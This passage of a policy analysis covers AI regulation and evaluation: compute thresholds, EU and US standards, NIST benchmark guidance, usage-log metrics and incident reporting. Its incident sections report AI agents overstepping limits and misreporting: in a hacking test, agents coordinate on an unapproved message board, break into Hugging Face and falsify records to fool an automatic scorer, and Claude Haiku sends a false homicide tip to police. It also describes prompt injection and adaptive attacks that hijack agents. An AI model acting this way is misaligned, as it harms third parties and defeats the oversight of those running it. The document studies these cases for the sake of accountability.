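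Neither law contains a list of tests. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that a model becomes dangerous once it completes half of ten hacking tasks. California can fine the developer for ignoring that result, but it has little legal basis for objecting that the tasks were too easy or of the wrong kind. Legislators left all four choices from the phone battery example to developers and required them to follow their own frameworks.

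The EU code has stricter requirements for test quality. Its third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This means that a result should not come from a flaw in the test, should hold outside the laboratory, and should be repeatable by others. The code also normally requires evaluators from outside the company.

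Some of the duties have little precedent in the frameworks of 2023. California protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally. Both texts also require incident reports. A company can still rewrite its framework, but in California it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### A quantity that developers know in advance

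The three laws use training compute to decide which models they cover before anyone has tested them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

For a language model of the usual design, a good approximation is

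C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. For each token, a parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

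A developer can do this calculation before training starts, since it has to choose both numbers to know how many chips it needs. But nobody can test a model's behavior until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer study, but not as a measure of their danger. The laws mostly use it this way, so if the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has some extra paperwork.

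If a training-compute threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody is required to examine it, and such misses probably become more common over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take a sixteenth as many 32 months later, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, but at 14 months the figure would still fall to about 2 × 10²⁵. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and training compute doesn't include that work.

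The companies had a more refined measure than raw training compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods. It should track a model's ability more closely, but only the developer can calculate it. Legislators preferred raw compute, which outsiders can at least compare with the chips a company has.

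In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden used the same figure in an executive order on AI that October, when no known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California wrote the number into SB 53 eight months later, and New York followed. Europe chose its lower figure in December 2023 to cover the most advanced models at the time, which the Commission took to be GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

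Europe's threshold should be easier to change. The Commission can amend it without a new law unless Parliament or the member states object. It can also add a smaller model to the list because of the model's abilities or number of users. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act classifies a second group of systems as high-risk because of their use, however little compute went into them. This group includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a place at school or a public benefit. The EU regulates these systems by its traditional method of setting general duties, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaving the details to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's official journal,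 is presumed to comply with the law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects. They missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. In October 2025 they tried to speed up the work by letting drafts that had passed their main vote skip the final one, and by giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. The first draft, on quality management, went to the national bodies for a vote the same month.

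The Commission then proposed to postpone the duties themselves, from August 2026 to December 2027 for providers of most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. A finished standard will create the presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed it.

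The code for general-purpose models took ten months, while the standards for high-risk uses were still incomplete after more than two years. The code was faster partly because the experts who wrote it did not need national bodies to vote for it, and partly because they could start from published company frameworks. Nobody had a comparable document for software that screens benefit claims. Official rules came first for the harms that developers had already learned to test for, and people turned down for a job or a benefit have to wait longer for rules that cover those decisions.

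### When the paperwork becomes the rule

Just Security argues that providers are meanwhile setting the standards themselves. In its account, a law requires a system to be accurate enough and to allow adequate human oversight, but no published document defines "enough" or "adequate". The provider must complete a compliance file, so it chooses its own definitions and records that its system meets them. When somebody is harmed and sues, the court looks for a standard and finds the one in the provider's file. Later providers then copy whatever the court accepted.

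One of its examples is an agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud with no official limit on false accusations. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a similar way and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, with immigrant parents suffering disproportionately. Just Security argues that a published limit on errors would have forced an earlier correction. A limit might have done so if the authority had also counted its errors honestly.

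The argument is plausible but still mostly a forecast, since Just Security cites no judgment in which a court adopted an AI provider's definition. It also acknowledges the risk to providers that a court or regulator may reject what they wrote. Providers still have an advantage, because a judge who rejects a provider's figure has to find another one.

Just Security proposes a useful test of any rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider "against something other than the provider's own choices". SB 53 largely fails this test because California compares a developer with the developer's own framework. The EU code does better because it has outside evaluators and a fixed list of risks, although each signatory still defines the level of risk it will accept.

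### A hiring rule from 1978

American employment law shows what can happen when officials do supply the details. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it does not explain how to measure a disparity. Four federal agencies did that in guidelines of 1978, which Just Security describes as written for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. The best-known part is the four-fifths rule. For each group, the employer calculates

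impact ratio = (share of the group selected) / (share selected in the most successful group).

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity, and the employer may then have to show that the test predicts job performance.

The threshold was a compromise. According to Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, some members of a California advisory panel in the early 1970s wanted 70 percent and others 90. It was not based on any company's records, and it was a workable rule for an employer who gave the same written test for years.

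AI lets employers screen many more applicants. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs through a large firm's website, and its software passes 50 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.9, which is above the threshold. Yet 250 fewer women than men have passed, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. An employer with only 20 applicants of each sex who passes ten men and seven women has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold but could easily be due to chance. Employers remember the simple ratio, although the guidelines also allow for statistical significance, so a careful agency could deal with both cases.

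It is also harder to keep proof current for software than for a paper test. A study showing that a paper test predicts performance stays useful as long as the test stays the same, but a vendor can update its software every month, and the guidelines do not settle how often the study must then be repeated. Just Security finds that neither Congress nor the agencies have written equivalent rules for machine learning, so companies write their own. New York City did pass a law on automated hiring tools, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish the results of a yearly audit, which reports the impact ratio from 1978 but applies no threshold to it.

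### NIST starts with benchmarks

In the United States, official guidance on testing is further along than binding rules. Most of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre. The centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It serves as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its national security work concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that is again much like the developers' own.

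In January 2026 the centre released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark evaluations that software marks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow. The centre also started with the kind that developers use most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people in the industry usually mean benchmarks when they talk about "evals".

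*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. Evaluators should also publish margins of error, avoid claims that go beyond the test, and think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers. The draft recommends benchmarks for structured tasks that have checkable answers and do not change much. A lot of ordinary use involves matters of opinion, changing conditions or a person working alongside the model, and the draft considers benchmarks less suitable in those cases.

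The draft soon influenced work abroad. In February 2026 a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU published its points of agreement on automated evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that these points reflect many of the centre's efforts, including the draft, and that the centre had drawn on work "in close concert with industry". In July the network published a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2. The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessment, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on how much a model helps people. It also warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the automatic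 marks against human judgement.

Two of the public comments on AI 800-2 proposed widening its scope. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came from researchers who had run 14 leading models more than 500 times. They found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly, and they wanted NIST to recommend measuring both. Two agents that each complete 70 percent of their tasks can differ in reliability. If one always fails on the same three tasks in ten, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. If the other has a 70 percent chance on every task, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 17 percent of the time, and its owner cannot tell in advance when it will fail.

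The other comment concerned discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups signed *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which drew on the alliance's own tests of whether language models steer home buyers by race. Alliance staff had to read the raw results to find invented facts and faulty questions that the automatic scoring had missed. The groups asked NIST to explicitly include discrimination in testing in areas such as housing and lending, and to require monitoring after release.

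It is hard to tell whose suggestions NIST has adopted, because its online news list included no final version of AI 800-2 in early December 2026 and the centre had said it did not plan to publish the comments. There are a few hints in the network's July guide, which refers readers to the Princeton group's research for tests of agents and gives advice similar to the alliance's on checking automatic marks by hand. But the guide excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which seem to include tests for racial steering. NIST handles other drafts more openly. Comments on its outline for a general standard on AI testing become part of the public record, and NIST may acknowledge important contributions in the final text.

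In August 2026 NIST released a broader draft framework, AI 200-2, which organisations can adapt to many kinds of AI, including agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This time NIST (2026) said that it might release the comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) then announced a draft on uplift, the extra help that people get from a model, with comments due by 22 February 2027. OpenAI's 2024 experiment with biologists and students tested for uplift.

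### How to measure a safe agent

Officials had fewer established measures to choose from for AI agents, which can act for a user by sending e-mails or changing files. In January 2026 the centre asked how the industry measures and improves the security of its agents. MeriTalk reports that the centre wanted examples and case studies from organisations' experience of "developing and deploying" them. It was therefore openly asking for the early operators' knowledge. The request covered only agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out ordinary chatbots and people who use agents to carry out cyber attacks.

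NIST (2026) reports about 400 submissions. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive ones and find that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Many filers named prompt injection as the main threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user.

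In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, asked the centre to develop repeatable ways of measuring reliability and resistance to prompt injection. The developers seem to have had no agreed measure of their own to propose.

NIST has also built its own tests. Its staff created a copy of an office software suite, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tried to hijack agents working there. They wrote a program that keeps improving its attacks and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. They found that fixed security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts. This is encouraging evidence that a public body can develop a measure without waiting for a company's version, at least when it has access to the models.

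Wallsten and Oh Lam also see a risk of lock-in in how agents prove their identity. Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to have digital identities much as employees do, while GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, would tie an agent's name to a domain. If NIST picks one design, every other company will have to design its products to fit it. Even a voluntary standard can have this effect, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require it. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think a single company could dictate the outcome now, because the filings came from so many parts of the industry.

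In February 2026 the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: helping industry lead the writing of standards, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching security and identity. The centre's guidelines on agent security were still forthcoming in late March. In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. Agreed names for attacks are a sensible first step, because laboratories can't compare attack success rates until they agree on what to count.

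### What the documents prove

An official measure can resemble a company's without either having come from the other. Both may have drawn on the same research, or there may be only a few sensible ways to measure the same thing. Documents establish where some measures came from, but the evidence for others is only suggestive.

| Measure | Evidence | Company influence |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks in SB 53 | The act's findings describe them as existing industry practice | Shown |
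| Published frameworks in RAISE | The governor said the law built on California's | Shown, at second hand |
| Risks in the EU code | Developers took part in the drafting, but so did many others | Suggestive |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | An earlier paper with company co-authors used the figure | Suggestive |
| Practices in AI 800-2 | NIST credits its work with leading US AI organisations | Shown in general, not for any one practice |
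| Impact ratio | Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 | None apparent |

SB 53 is the clearest case of developers' practices entering law. In the act's opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what leading developers were already doing. Even here, the evidence concerns the frameworks as documents and does not show that legislators copied any particular test.

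In other cases, a company and the government both shape the measure. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, developed with NIST's centre. Scale, which sells testing services, had experts prepare the questions, but the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

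Existing benchmarks also enter official work because they are convenient. NIST used the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual descendant of MMLU, to demonstrate a better way of calculating margins of error. This use falls far short of making the benchmarks a standard, but Highleyman's punch cards spread in the same way. A programme that NIST announced in July 2026 instead tests models on data that the agency keeps hidden. The programme is still small, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results.

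Evidence of developers' influence is sometimes secret. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for records about the administration's testing framework and reached an agreement with it in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of that framework the developers suggested.

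### What Congress would leave open

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator would therefore probably have to decide many questions that SB 53 leaves to developers, such as which abilities to test and what result is bad enough to stop a release. NIST is in the same department, so its guides would be the obvious place to start.

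The bills differ in how soon officials would have to set a safety standard. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so officials would need some pass mark from the start. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see test results that developers can now choose not to publish. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

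## 2024 to 2026: records of AI systems in use

An evaluator inside an AI company could read records of use as well as test results. A company that runs models on its own servers handles every request and reply, so it can count conversations by topic, requests that its filters block, the minutes an agent works before it stops, and the times a user interrupts it. It can also count the incidents that somebody notices. Companies began to publish some of these figures in late 2024, and laws now require them to report the worst incidents.

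### Conversations by topic

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses the company's model Claude to sort conversations so that employees don't have to read them. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude names the groups and arranges them under broader topics. Clio discards any group with too few users, to protect their privacy. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the right topics with 94 percent accuracy.

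Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer service. Web and mobile app development was the most common use, at just over 10 percent of conversations, followed by education at about 7 percent and business strategy at nearly 6 percent. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers drew one message from each, and language models classified it by purpose. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of all messages, and programming only 4.2 percent.

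A committee's choice of records matters because Claude attracted more programmers, so a standard based on Anthropic's logs would describe a different population from one based on OpenAI's. Both studies covered only consumer accounts. OpenAI left out people who said they were under 18, which is sensible for privacy but means its study can't inform rules about teenagers.

OpenAI came closer to measuring a harm in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small changes in the definition could greatly change such a low figure. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT helped those people or made things worse.

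### Requests that filters block

Most blocked requests may be false alarms, so their number can be a poor measure of attempted misuse. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If engineers halve the false alarms, the total number of blocked requests falls by almost half, even though misuse has not changed.

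The count also omits any traffic that bypasses the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap of this kind. On the same contractor platforms, a few people at data-labelling firms obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the access had been open for several weeks.

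### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed published attempt to measure agents from records of use. It uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified these actions because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

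| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time Claude Code works before stopping | About 45 seconds |
| Time exceeded by one turn in a thousand | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which new users let it act without approval | About 20% |
| The same for users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that new users interrupt | 5% |
| Turns that experienced users interrupt | About 9% |
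| Other companies' tool calls with some human involvement | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Working time is a poor measure of independence. A faster model appears less autonomous because it finishes the same job sooner, and a model appears more autonomous when users give it harder tasks. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and presents the figure as the net result of several changes.

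Interruption rates have the same weakness as California's disengagement rates. Experienced users interrupt more often, probably because they have stopped approving each step and watch for trouble instead. A company could therefore lower its interruption rate by attracting beginners, without improving its system. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two changes together are better evidence of improvement than the fall in interventions alone, although Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

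The figure for irreversible actions depends on the unit. If a job takes 100 tool calls and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55 percent.

The true share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much lower, because these actions probably cluster in certain jobs. Anthropic cannot calculate this share for other companies' agents because it cannot reliably link their requests into jobs. It also cannot tell whether an apparent financial trade was real or part of a test. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper limit.

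Anthropic used the study to advise policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, which it thinks would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The data partly support this, because experienced users seem to supervise in another way. But nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the program and see whether it works. A clerk who lets an agent decide benefit claims can't check the decisions that way. An approval rule would also slow down Anthropic's product for its customers, so it would be better to have evidence from other operators before relying on the advice.

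At least one way to measure an AI agent's autonomy needs no records of use. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the research organisation GovAI, proposes scoring the code that controls an agent instead of watching the agent run. An outsider with the code could repeat the scoring, but the score would not measure how much freedom users give the agent.

### What the company cannot see

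The largest gap in these records is harm to people other than the user. If someone asks a chatbot for a friendly letter and uses it to defraud an elderly relative, the log contains the letter but not the relative's lost savings. This harm is harder to notice than an immobilised robotaxi, which blocks a street in public view.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's immediate output from its later effects, such as changes in how people behave or work. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only the output, and recommend field tests and continuing contact with the people affected. Chat logs are better than benchmarks here because they come from real use, but they usually end when the user closes the window. A company would have to follow up with users, or link its records to those of a school or hospital, to learn whether a student forgot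 how to write an essay or a patient followed bad advice.

Developers receive no records of use from models that people download and run themselves. They can count downloads, but one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. A company that keeps its models on its own servers could more easily meet a standard that requires evidence from use. For an open model, there would be little evidence to measure unless the businesses running it also reported.

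### What counts as an incident

Incident reports can fill some of these gaps because they begin with harm. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU code adds deadlines. California's SB 53 has a narrower definition:

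| Event | EU code: first report | SB 53: report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a catastrophe under the act |
| Serious cyber breach involving the model | 5 days | 15 days, if it is a catastrophe, or if stolen model weights or loss of control lead to injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe |
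| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Mostly not covered |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | No separate category | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the test was not designed to elicit it |

California shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The AI Act separately requires reports on high-risk systems, generally within 15 days, but this duty will matter mostly once the postponed rules for those systems apply.

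These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that notices nothing has no deadline to meet. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. Both systems try to add other sources of information. The EU code expects companies to check sources such as police and media reports and to make it easy for users to report incidents. California must provide a way for the public to report incidents, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

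Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a model from economics to show why outside evidence matters. A vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much harm to prevent, and a customer then decides how closely to monitor it. In their specification, the chance of producing usable evidence of harm is

p = 1 − e^(−αt − βm),

where t is how auditable the vendor makes the system, m is the customer's monitoring, and α and β are how much each contributes. The vendor makes the system only as auditable as the rules require, because more evidence brings more penalties. A customer who can't easily leave has little reason to monitor, so the vendor also prevents less harm.

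In their example, the probability of harm is 37 percent when switching is expensive and nobody audits independently. It falls to 27 percent when switching is cheap, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real company. The model includes incident reports as a separate source of evidence that the vendor can't suppress, which is true only when somebody else can discover the incident. Two cases from July 2026 show how uncertain that discovery can be.

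### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They accessed parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that one or two agents were earlier believed to be responsible.

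OpenAI had records of trouble well before the attack. According to the company's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took that service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

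The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A new alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led investigators to connect the two events on 20 July and realise, four days after the announcement, that OpenAI's own agents might be the attackers. Hugging Face could have reported a breach but could not have classified it as an AI incident, because only OpenAI's records identified the agents.

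Under the EU code, the attack looks like a serious cyber breach, though it is less certain that the code applies to an unreleased research model. If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, to report it. The attack fits California's definition less well because nobody was hurt and, although agents tried to falsify records of their actions, METR found that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

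The falsified records also make it harder to build a metric on logs. METR found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent. All the examples it saw were small, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR considered these agents less reliable than human researchers.

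### A false tip to the police

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet.

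The search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as serious.

It did find milder ones. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam, and that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

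The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or reached data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and suspended live internet access in all its internal tests. It considered the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for a message in a spam folder. The log would have looked the same if a detective had spent a week on the tip, although the impact would have been greater.

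The EU code and SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because the harm was slight. The police had the message from the first day but had no way to know that a model had written it. Anthropic had the model's transcript and took about two months to notice. A duty to report only serious harm will miss many events like this, which are useful because they reveal a fault before it does much damage.

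### Outsiders with access to the records

Some outsiders can now examine such records directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to keep systematic logs of misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

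METR's investigation at OpenAI was limited. Three people spent six days on the premises, answering seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen. They could not use the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it, though OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it had noted the omission. METR also acknowledged that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and one LessWrong reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that a report written on such terms should not be called independent. That goes too far, given how much embarrassing detail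 METR published.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access much like its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

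METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, which is a real safeguard. But readers could not redo the analysis, and METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

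OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now has people at both companies, so it may be the first outside group able to compare their records of use under one definition. It would still need both companies' permission to publish the figures.

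### Which measures might become standards

These records have had little visible influence on standards so far. None of the laws and official drafts discussed earlier limits working time, interruptions or blocked requests, and no document shows that a committee took a metric from Clio or from the studies of ChatGPT and agents. The clearest effect is at OpenAI. After its work on suicide and other mental health emergencies, the company said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Records of use thus helped add a common harm to those a developer tests for, which the frameworks of 2023 had not done.

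Incident counts are probably closest to adoption, because the law already requires the reports. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also published a common reporting framework with 29 items. This gives officials a starting form, but they have no agreed denominator for calculating rates. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its wider search counted four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but a company free to choose would prefer the lower one.

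The time between an incident and its discovery is another strong candidate. It needs only two dates, and it would have captured much of what went wrong in 2026:

| Incident | Time to discovery |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' compromise of Hugging Face | About 9 days from its start |
| Claude's false police tip | About two months |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | About seven months |

This measure could reward a company for not looking. Anthropic's average would have been better if it had never found the January break-in. A committee could reduce the problem by also requiring companies to search old records regularly, with an outsider choosing some of the samples.

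The share of actions that a person approves would be the easiest figure to adopt for agents. The committees writing the European standards need a way to test human oversight, and any company can take this figure from its logs. Anthropic's study is the main published evidence on the figure, but it also provides the main argument against using it. The time agents work unattended is equally easy to measure. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, so the company is well ahead in describing how such agents are used. If a committee asked for typical values next year, it would have few other sources.

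## 2024 to 2026: do the AI measures track safety?

Anthropic could tell a committee how long its agents usually work alone, but not how long they can safely do so. Before such a figure can serve as a safety standard, someone has to show that it tracks safety. At a minimum, systems with better scores should do less harm in use. The score should also depend on something besides general ability, because otherwise a developer can raise it by training a larger model and claim that the model is safer. And it should still track safety once developers try to improve it. Bank supervisors could check value at risk against daily trading losses. AI measures have had few checks of that kind, so most of the evidence concerns their link with general ability and whether they remain valid when developers optimize for them.

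### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that do well on ordinary tasks also do well on safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

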